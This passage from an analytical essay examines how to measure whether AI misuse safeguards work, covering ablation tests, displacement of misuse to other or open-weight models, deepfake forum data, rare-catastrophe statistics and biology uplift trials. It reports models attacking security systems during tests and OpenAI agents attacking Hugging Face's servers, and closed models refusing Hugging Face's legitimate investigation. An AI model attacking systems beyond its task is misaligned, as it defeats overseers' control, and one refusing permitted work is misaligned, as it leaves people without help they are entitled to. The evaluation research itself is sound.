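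The method requires a randomised trial, which Chen and Oberst call a core limitation. For AI safeguards, a further difficulty is that the model behind the filter also changes. If the new model makes misuse five times as likely to succeed, the 300 requests that get through might cause 150 incidents instead of 30, so letting a request through is no longer neutral. The trial can help predict the effect of a new filter on the same model, but it can't fill the empty cell for a new model.

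### What ablation tests recover

The dangerous model without safeguards does exist inside the company, so the company can run an ablation test, first with the safeguards off and then with them on, to measure both the 10 percent and the 4 percent under test conditions. Both runs use the same model and the same requests, which removes confounding by indication.

Engineers can test a model with and without a separate filter by turning the filter off. Refusal training is part of the model's parameters and cannot be turned off, so the same comparison requires a second model trained without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which the company used to measure how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign. Such a variant may differ from the released model in more than its willingness to help.

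The result also depends on which model the engineers test. In one comparison, Opus 5.5, tested without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, refused malicious requests less often than any other model. A filter would have more requests to stop on Opus 5.5 than on a model that refuses most of them by itself. For the same reason, Anthropic could not have measured the effect of its ASL-3 classifiers on Opus 4 from its pre-launch tests, in which outsiders tried to defeat the classifiers on the weaker Sonnet 3.7. Those tests belong in the other empty cell of the table, the old model with the new safeguards.

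Anthropic reported that its tests suggested the classifiers could substantially reduce successful attempts to bypass the model's protections, while using moderately more computing power. OpenAI has published more exact numbers for Astra, but they compare two models. In cybersecurity tests designed to overcome refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. So the share that got through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. If an answer from Astra were five times as likely to lead to a successful attack as one from Sol, the two models would be about equally dangerous on these requests, since 8.5 × 5 is 42.5.

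OpenAI also tested whether each model, when given very hard hacking tasks, would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The safeguards monitored the tests without intervening, so the difference reflects the models. Measuring the safeguards' effect on Sol would require knowing how many of those attempts they would have stopped.

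Monitoring is harder to test on single requests, because it works by detecting a pattern and alerting someone. When OpenAI replayed the record of its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, its new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay could not show whether staff would have stopped the attack in that time.

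An ablation test holds the requests fixed and measures how safeguards change the model's output, but in practice safeguards also change who makes requests. Suppose 1,000 people would try to misuse the new model if it had no safeguards, and 100 of them would succeed. With safeguards, 400 of them don't try, and 24 of the other 600 (4 percent) succeed. The safeguards have prevented 76 successes with this model. An ablation test on the 600 requests in the developer's logs would find only 36 (60 successes without safeguards minus 24 with them), because the logs contain no requests from the 400 people who never tried.

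## Does blocking misuse of one model move it to another?

When a chatbot refuses to help with an attack, the attacker can easily try another one. Some attackers will give up and some will rephrase the request, but others will do the same harm with a different model. This last response is an example of displacement, a harmful spillover in which blocked misuse moves to another model, site or method.

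Vaccines also affect people who never receive them, though usually for the better, since a vaccinated person is less likely to infect anyone else. Vaccine researchers measure these effects by comparing whole communities. Doing the same with AI safeguards would be very useful, but everyone who uses AI belongs to more or less the same community.

### Direct, indirect and overall effects

Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, defined the effects a treatment can have when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. For example, suppose nobody in one town has had a flu vaccine, and 10 percent of people catch flu. In a similar town, half the people have had the vaccine, and 2 percent of them catch flu, compared with 6 percent of their unvaccinated neighbours.

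The direct effect is the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same town, 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. The indirect effect is the difference between unvaccinated people in the two towns, 10 − 6 = 4 points. Their sum is the total effect, the 8-point difference between a vaccinated person in the second town and an unvaccinated person in the first. The overall effect is the difference between the two towns' averages. The second town's average is 4 percent, so vaccinating half of it reduced flu by 10 − 4 = 6 points.

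A health minister deciding whether to pay for the vaccine needs to know its overall effect. A trial that compared neighbours in the second town would find an effect of only 4 points, because the unvaccinated neighbours benefit too. Such comparisons can understate the overall effect by much more. Between 1985 and 1988, researchers in Matlab, Bangladesh, randomly gave women and children a cholera vaccine or a placebo, and later analysts grouped their households into 700 neighbourhoods. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, reports that the direct effect generally shrank as coverage rose. In the neighbourhoods with the highest coverage, vaccinated people did not seem significantly safer than their unvaccinated neighbours. Someone who looked only at those neighbourhoods might have thought the vaccine useless, although its overall effect was larger where more people had it.

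Hudgens and Halloran showed that researchers could estimate all these effects by randomly assigning each community a level of vaccine coverage, say 30 or 60 percent, and then randomly choosing who in that community gets the vaccine. Halloran knows of no vaccine trial that has done this. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial of health advice in Honduras that used this design, assigning clusters of villages to different levels of coverage and then choosing households at random.

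Vaccine researchers more often randomise only the communities. In Senegal, they divided 20 villages into two groups and offered children a flu vaccine in one and a polio vaccine in the other, so that families could not tell which group they were in. They visited every home weekly to look for flu, including in unvaccinated people. In the second year, flu was 52.8 percent lower in children who had the flu vaccine than in children who had the polio vaccine, and 36.0 percent lower in the whole population.

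In the first year, the estimated indirect effect on the main seasonal strain was a 15.4 percent reduction, but the data were consistent with effects ranging from a 22 percent increase to a 41 percent reduction. A trial that randomised leading AI developers would probably have fewer units than this trial, which randomised villages.

### Why AI has no separate villages

These designs assume partial interference, meaning that people can affect others in their own group but not in other groups. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, which applies the same effects to infections prevented by vaccination, assumes that people in different groups have no contact. That is roughly true of villages some distance apart, but not of the users of two chatbots, because the same person can use both. Grouping people by country is not much better, since an attacker in one country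 can use a model served from another against a victim in a third.

If everyone can use every model, there is no separate community to serve as a comparison. A developer could still randomise which of its own accounts get the safeguard, but its logs wouldn't show what blocked users do on other models.

The researchers in Honduras also assumed that a household's outcome depends on its own treatment and on the share of treated households in its village, regardless of which households those are. The equivalent assumption for AI would be that only the share of models with a safeguard matters. This would be a bad assumption, because if nine out of ten models have excellent safeguards and the tenth is capable and has none, attackers can all use the tenth.

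### One hundred attackers

Suppose 100 people want to commit a serious crime with the help of AI. Without a new safeguard, 60 would use model A, 30 model B and 10 an open-weight model. An attacker succeeds 10 percent of the time with A or B and 5 percent of the time with the open-weight model, which is less capable. Model A's developer then introduces a safeguard that blocks 48 of the 60 attackers using A. Of those 48, 16 move to B, 8 move to the open-weight model and 24 give up.

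| | Attackers without the safeguard | Expected successes | Attackers with the safeguard | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (10%) | 60 | 6.0 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Model B (10%) | 30 | 3.0 | 46 | 4.6 |
| Open-weight model (5%) | 10 | 0.5 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Gave up | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 9.5 | 100 | 6.7 |

Successful attacks fall from 9.5 to 6.7, so blocking averts 2.8 overall. The 24 people who gave up account for 2.4 of these, and the eight who now have to use a worse model account for the other 0.4.

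The developer of A would see only the successes with its own model, which fall from 6.0 to 1.2. Even with perfect records, it would credit the safeguard with averting 4.8. This is the direct effect on A. The indirect effect is the two extra successes elsewhere, 1.6 with B and 0.4 with the open-weight model, which don't appear in the developer's records.

A more careful analyst might use B as a control, in case something else had reduced crime that month. Successes fall by 4.8 with A and rise by 1.6 with B, so a difference-in-differences estimate is

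(1.2 − 6.0) − (4.6 − 3.0) = −4.8 − 1.6 = −6.4.

The analyst has double-counted the misuse that moved, as with Grok's restriction to paying users. The resulting estimate is more than double the true effect and less accurate than the developer's simple count. Using a control that nobody moves to would remove the double counting, but the estimate would then be 4.8, which is the effect on A alone.

The safeguard's overall effect depends on what the blocked attackers do next. It would have averted no successful attacks if all 48 had moved to B, and 4.8 if all 48 had given up. With the same movements as in the table, the safeguard would increase the number of successful attacks if attackers succeeded more than 27.5 percent of the time with B.

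The safeguard's effect also depends on which attackers give up, so knowing how many moved is not enough to work it out. The example so far gives every attacker the same chance of success with a given model, but people who persist after being blocked are probably more determined and perhaps more skilled. Suppose the 24 who move would have succeeded 15 percent of the time with A, and the 24 who give up only 5 percent of the time. A's records would still show 4.8 fewer successful attacks. But the 16 who move to B would now succeed 2.4 times and the eight who move to the open-weight model 0.6 times, so the safeguard would prevent 1.8 successful attacks instead of 2.8.

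### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Researchers usually cannot follow attackers from one chatbot to another, but they can count posts on public websites. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Its operators said that a critical service provider had permanently cut them off.

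MrDeepfakes had itself grown out of an earlier ban. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that Reddit closed its deepfakes forum, which had over 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, and that many of the members moved to the site.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the Act's passage and the closure as a single intervention. They used data from November 2024 to September 2025 on three forums that stayed open: the anonymous message board 4chan and two sexual-content sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

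#### Method and results

They needed to estimate how much people would have posted in each forum's deepfake section if neither event had happened. For this they used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of sections that the events should not have affected, in this case sections for other kinds of pornography on the same site. If Yⱼₜ is the number of posts in section j in week t, the estimate for that week is

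Ŷₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ.

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The researchers choose them so that Ŷ follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the intervention. The estimated effect is the gap between actual posts and Ŷ in the 23 weeks afterwards.

To check whether a gap might be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the intervention had targeted it. They ranked the sections by how much worse the synthetic control fitted after the intervention than before it. A deepfake section that ranks first out of 27 has a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

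| Forum and section | Outcome | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 |
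| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 |

Newly active contributors are people who had not posted in the previous two months. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section and found that 86.1 percent asked for fake explicit images of someone. The 4chan comparison covered only ten sections, so its p-value, which looks weak, could not have been lower than 0.100. The researchers conclude that the intervention moved activity between sites rather than suppressing it.

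#### What else could explain the gains

On Website A, posts began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before the House had voted or MrDeepfakes had closed. Users may have been anticipating the Act. Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to complete an assessment of illegal content by 16 March, is another possible cause. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated their analysis with the intervention starting on that date and found similar gaps, of 762.7 posts and 102.7 contributors a week. The change in fit also became much larger, but this is partly automatic, because the weeks in which the gap was opening no longer count as "before". Something seems to have changed on Website A in March, but they acknowledge that the test cannot show what it was.

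The other forums didn't have an early rise, but their data have other problems. An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and its sections may have recovered at different speeds. Website B had only recently introduced its label for AI-generated images, so some of the growth there may have come from people starting to use the label. They could also have used it for images they would previously have posted under "celebrities", where posts fell.

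#### Did total harm fall?

A closure can reduce total successes even if successes with other models rise, so those gains have to be compared with what the closure removed. In the example of the 100 attackers, successes with the other two models rose by 2.0 while the total fell by 2.8.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors over its lifetime, a rough average of 134 posts a week over seven years. The significant gains on Websites A and B add up to about 840 posts a week, even without 4chan. So if the intervention caused those gains, total posts rose, unless people were posting on MrDeepfakes at more than six times its average rate when it closed.

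However, the gains look too big for displacement to explain. Website A's extra 111 newly active contributors a week add up to more than 2,500 over the 23 weeks, more than ever contributed to MrDeepfakes. Some may have been viewers who had never posted before, and the count can include the same person twice if they return after two months without posting. But many probably came from elsewhere or were new to deepfakes.

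Better image generators would explain this growth at least as well. They would increase posting in the AI sections and hardly affect the others, so the synthetic control estimate would include that increase in the effect of the Act and the closure. If better generators caused the growth, MrDeepfakes would probably have grown too had it stayed open, and closing it might have prevented some harm even though posting grew elsewhere.

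Posts are also an imperfect measure of harm. The study does not count views and weights all posts equally. Most of the 4chan requests seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates, who may suffer more than a film star from a picture that their friends see. The researchers also found no evidence that the three forums were removing material, so we can learn little from the results about how the Act works when platforms comply. The study is good evidence that demand for deepfakes survived both events, but it doesn't establish whether those events increased or reduced harm.

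If researchers measured harm to victims directly, they would not need to trace where users went. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite an example from 2018, when two large sex-advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against sex trafficking. Advertising on offshore sites grew within months, and researchers who studied the closures found no apparent effect on violence against women. A count of violence includes violence by customers of every site, so displacement cannot distort it in the same way. Researchers still have to compare that count with an estimate of how much violence there would have been without the closures.

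### Open-weight models as a destination

The eight attackers in the example who moved to the open-weight model would be the hardest to study. If B's developer cooperated, it could search its logs for the 16 who arrived from A, but there are no such logs for the open-weight model.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot withdraw it after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an asymmetry, because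 a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

The effect of releasing an open-weight model is also harder to identify because the release is permanent, whereas economists could check their estimates for Italy's ChatGPT ban when access returned. Attackers will have the open-weight model as an alternative during every later study of a safeguard on a closed model, so the results may not apply to the years before the release.

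Not everyone blocked from a closed model can switch to an open-weight one. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so they expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk of misuse at the frontier. A safeguard on a closed model might therefore stop many amateurs but few of these groups. In some areas, though, beginners can misuse a model without running it themselves. Ding and colleagues describe apps that let anyone "undress" a person in a photograph within minutes, and tens of thousands of variants of open-weight image models built for making such pictures.

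#### How far behind they are

Attackers lose less by switching to open-weight models if those models are nearly as good as closed ones. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. One of its earlier estimates was three months.

The lag can be longer on particular tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag in hacking was six to ten months.

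Even within hacking, the gap depends on the task. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. In biology, the gap has sometimes been tiny. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an OpenAI test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, in which gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, so an attacker who needed that knowledge would have lost little by switching to the open-weight model.

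#### Harm delayed and harm averted

The lag also affects how long a safeguard's benefits last. Suppose the 24 attackers who gave up try again four months later, when a new open-weight model matches model A, and succeed 2.4 times. A study that ended after three months would report 2.8 attacks averted, but the safeguard averted only 0.4 and delayed the other 2.4.

Meanwhile the closed models will have improved, and safeguards on the new ones will keep attackers away from the latest capabilities. So safeguards may permanently hold attackers a few months behind. To see what this could be worth, suppose attackers' success rate with the best closed model, if it had no safeguards, would double every year. Suppose also that safeguards push them all onto open-weight models that are L months behind. Their success rate is then lower by a fraction

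1 − 2^(−L/12).

Safeguards reduce successful attacks by 44 percent with a lag of ten months, but by 21 percent with a lag of four months. The same safeguards on the closed models would be about half as effective with the shorter lag because of other developers' actions.

A delay can also avert harm if defenders use the time to prepare. If they fixed enough weaknesses in those four months to halve the returning attackers' chances, the 24 would succeed 1.2 times, and the safeguard would have averted 1.6 attacks. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that the narrower gap leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare. Four months may be enough to repair software, but it is probably much too short to prepare for a new biological weapon.

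All this assumes that attackers switch models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found in 2026 that models stripped of their safeguards were easy to obtain and always failed its safety tests. But the group found no evidence of terrorists using them, apart from one extremist chatbot. It had earlier listed 30 cases of plots assisted by AI of some kind, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The lack of evidence is not surprising because nobody can monitor models without safeguards, so it is hard to say how much displacement of this kind has happened.

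Safeguards can also move legitimate users to another model. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated an attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, advanced closed models refused to help because they misclassified the investigation as an attempted break-in, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. An ablation test would have counted those refusals as lost work, but the real loss was smaller because Hugging Face could do the work with another model. Similarly, the real benefit of blocking an attacker is smaller when the attacker finds an alternative.

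### Safeguards that help elsewhere

Some spillovers reduce harm. If A's developer publishes its method for blocking attacks, B's developer may copy it. Suppose B then blocks 23 of the 46 attackers it has after the displacement, and all 23 give up. Successes with B fall to 2.3 and the total falls to 4.4, so A's safeguard and the copy together avert 5.1 attacks. A's records still show 4.8. A difference-in-differences estimate of A against B, which was far too high without copying, is now too low at 4.1, because the analyst takes the fall in B's successes from 3.0 to 2.3 as a sign that crime was falling anyway.

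A may not have caused B to introduce its safeguard. Zhang reports that safety policies became standard among large AI companies after the May 2024 summit in Seoul, and that nearly all of them set thresholds for the same two dangers: hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies may have copied each other, or they may have responded separately to the same governments and research. If B would have introduced its safeguard anyway, the attacks it stops are not a spillover from A.

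Sharing information about attackers could have a similar effect. If A's developer warned B's developer about the accounts it had blocked, and B's developer used the warning to stop eight of the 16 attackers who arrived, there would be 0.8 fewer successes and the overall effect would rise from 2.8 to 3.6. A's logs would not change, so a developer that judged its safeguards by those logs would see no benefit from such warnings and might stop sending them.

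A law can also influence companies before it applies to them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention that CivitAI, a platform long associated with sexual deepfakes, tightened its policies in April 2025 as it expected more scrutiny. If that made deepfakes harder to produce, the coming Act had a benefit that would not appear as a fall in activity at a site that had closed or a rise at one that had grown. The three forums in the study all continued to allow deepfakes, so one would expect to find displaced users there. An estimate of the overall effect would also have to include the places that users left and the people who stopped making deepfakes altogether.

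## How many catastrophes would it take to measure a reduction?

Researchers could count hundreds of posts a week on the deepfake forums, but the attacks that developers worry about most hardly ever happen. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes successful biological attacks as exceedingly rare, partly because the few people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise. No large biological attack has yet involved AI, so even with a perfect control group, researchers would have no attacks to compare.

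Unlike the earlier obstacles, this one is mostly statistical imprecision, which more data would reduce. But more data would require more catastrophes, and it might take centuries for enough of them to occur.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose catastrophes happen independently of each other at a steady average rate. The number in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. If ten are expected in a century, the standard deviation is about three, so seven or thirteen would be unremarkable.

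Now suppose a safeguard halves the rate. An analyst wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, which is called the power of the test, and no more than a 5 percent chance of announcing an effect if there is none. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the rate, so the difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or 0.71. The expected difference has to be 2.8 times as large as this (1.96 for the 5 percent and 0.84 for the 80 percent). If n is the expected number of catastrophes without the safeguard,

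√n − √(n/2) = 2.8 × 0.71,

which gives an n of about 46. The analyst therefore needs enough time for about 46 catastrophes without the safeguard and 23 with it. If there is one catastrophe a decade without the safeguard, that means 460 years under each condition.

| Reduction in the rate | Expected events without the safeguard | Expected events with it | Years under each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
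| 90% | 11 | 1 | 110 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 | 460 |
| 20% | 350 | 280 | 3,500 |

The first row comes from an exact test, because the square-root method is too crude for such small numbers. Splitting the world in two and protecting one half would not save time. Each half would have half as many catastrophes, so the analyst would have to watch both for 920 years.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent for new causal claims, which would raise the number of catastrophes needed from 46 to about 78. Neither threshold is a serious obstacle for common harms. If a filter halved the number of frauds from 100 a month to 50, one month with the filter and one without would usually be enough to detect the change.

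### Years without a catastrophe

If catastrophes occur at a rate of λ a year, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. So after T years without a catastrophe, an analyst can rule out rates above about 3/T a year with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. ChatGPT launched about four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.75 a year. Ruling out a rate above one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

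Years without a catastrophe also do little to settle whether safeguards work. Suppose one observer thinks there would be a catastrophe every ten years on average with or without the safeguards, and another thinks the safeguards have reduced this to one every twenty years. Four years without a catastrophe had a 67 percent chance if the first observer is right and an 82 percent chance if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the second a 55 percent probability. Even that may be too high, because the models of 2023 were far weaker than current ones, so the years when people used them provide little evidence about the safeguards on current models.

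Makers of self-driving cars face a milder form of this problem. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the rule of three, a fleet would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles, which existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

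Makers of self-driving cars can collect more data by putting more cars on the road, and they can compare it with how often human drivers kill people. AI developers have no such baseline, because nobody has observed how often catastrophes would happen without safeguards.

### When a few events cause most of the harm

The calculations so far have treated all catastrophes as equally bad, but the harm probably has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events account for most of it.

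Suppose small attacks kill 100 people every year, and each year there is also a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills a million. The expected number of deaths is

100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,100 a year.

There is a 90 percent chance that a decade will pass without the large attack. Deaths would then average 100 a year, about a hundredth of the expected number. If the large attack did happen, deaths would average at least 100,100 a year, about ten times the expected number.

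A safeguard that halved deaths from small attacks would save 50 lives a year, and researchers could easily detect the change. A safeguard that reduced the chance of the large attack from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 1,000 lives a year on average, but nobody would notice. A safeguard that halved deaths from small attacks but raised the chance of the large one to 1.1 percent would look like a success, even though it would cause 950 more deaths a year on average.

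A distribution can have a heavy tail without such a sharp division between small and large attacks. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an event is larger than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible size and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.1, the worst 1 percent of events cause about 66 percent of the harm, and a record of 50 events has a 60 percent chance of including none of them. If α is 1 or less, the average harm per event does not converge, however long the record is.

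*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to many of the catastrophes that advanced AI could cause because they have not anticipated them. It proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. This could draw attention to dangers that a record of small attacks would miss, but the probabilities would still rest on judgement.

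### What a first catastrophe would show

In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examined how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur. A single attack could test predictions like these, because investigators might learn which model the attackers used, how they got past its safeguards and whether anyone had ignored a warning.

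They would learn much less about the rate of such attacks. One catastrophe in four years is consistent with any rate from about one every 160 years to 1.4 a year, at 95 percent confidence. It should also do little to settle the argument between the two observers, because it is only about 1.6 times as likely if the safeguards do nothing as it is if they halve the rate. Most people would probably treat it as much stronger evidence, especially if the attackers had used a protected model. But nobody could tell from the attack how many others the safeguards had stopped.

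Developers and governments would presumably respond to the attack by strengthening safeguards, and might then take credit for the years that followed without another one. If such attacks occur once a decade on average, there is a 61 percent chance of none in the next five years even if the new measures do nothing.

### Surrogate outcomes

Researchers cannot count enough catastrophes to measure a reduction, so they measure surrogate outcomes, which are more frequent and stand in for the rare harm. Doctors do this when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes. Surrogates for biological attacks include the share of dangerous requests that a model answers, its score on a virology exam, and the number of novices who can complete laboratory tasks with its help.

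In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome that matters. The treatment must affect S, S must predict Y, and

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The equation means that once an analyst knows the surrogate, knowing who had the treatment does not improve the prediction of the outcome. Blood pressure would not meet this condition for a drug that lowers it but also damages the liver, because two patients with the same blood pressure would have different prospects depending on whether they took the drug.

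Surrogates can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a randomised trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that generally goes with better outcomes, but makes the outcome worse.

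The same thing could happen with a filter. Say a chatbot gives 1,000 dangerous answers a month, mostly to people who are only curious. Ten users are planning attacks, and because they ask openly, the developer's monitoring catches eight of them. The other two attack. Now suppose the developer had added a filter that cut dangerous answers to 100 a month, and the same ten users had disguised their requests in response. Five still get answers, monitoring catches one of those five, and the other four attack. The filter cuts dangerous answers by 90 percent but doubles attacks from two to four. It fails Prentice's criterion because it changes the relationship between answers and attacks, from two attacks per 1,000 answers to four per 100.

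Researchers can test the criterion only if they have data on both the surrogate and the outcome. They could perhaps do this for fraud, by checking whether filters that reduce dangerous answers also reduce fraud. For catastrophes, they would have to assume that a surrogate is valid or argue for it from what they know about how attacks work. Tests on the model alone may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart.

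### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift trials use a surrogate somewhat closer to real harm. They randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure how much better those people perform a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked individually in a Massachusetts laboratory. They had 39 four-hour sessions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. To succeed on the main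 measure, participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that is not known to cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These numbers are too small to show that AI was unhelpful, since they are consistent with anything from a fall of three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. On growing cells alone, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the low success rates weakened the one they had planned.

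The trial therefore also had too few events. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but only nine people succeeded. They calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with 80 percent power would take about 320 people in each group.

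AI made a clearer difference to biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to over 17 percent with it, although AI made no clear difference to long written answers on virology. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A safeguard that removed this help would look valuable in a trial of computer tasks but might look almost pointless in a laboratory trial.

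#### Why AI helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills people can learn only by practice. Hong and colleagues found some support for this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute more of the failures to the models. In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI had requested the right DNA pieces but only 12 had assembled them correctly, so a lack of practical skill seemed to be the main problem. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of pieces and method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent, which is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it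 suggests that bad advice caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak barrier anyway, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

#### Newer models

A new laboratory trial could settle more of this than a reanalysis, but nobody seems to have published one with 2026 models. One of the earlier trial's authors, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), reports that the earlier trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The post recommends running such trials regularly, ideally every six months, to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide.

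Developers have mostly relied on those quicker tests. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on scenarios for a biological catastrophe. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In the catastrophe trial, the assessors judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

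*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three newer tests. An OpenAI model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis in one, develops computational methods in another, and carries out work in a simulated laboratory in the third. None of them measures what a person can do with the model's help.

### From uplift to harm averted

An uplift trial compares access to AI with no access, as the studies of Italy's ban on ChatGPT did, so even a precise trial would not measure the effect of a safeguard. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers switched off. If a future trial of this design found that 5 percent of people succeed without AI and 20 percent succeed with it, the classifiers could lower the success rate by at most about 15 percentage points. To find out how much they do lower it, researchers would need a third group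 using the models with the classifiers switched on.

Success in the laboratory is also only one step towards an attack. The number of attacks in a year is roughly

N × a × b × c,

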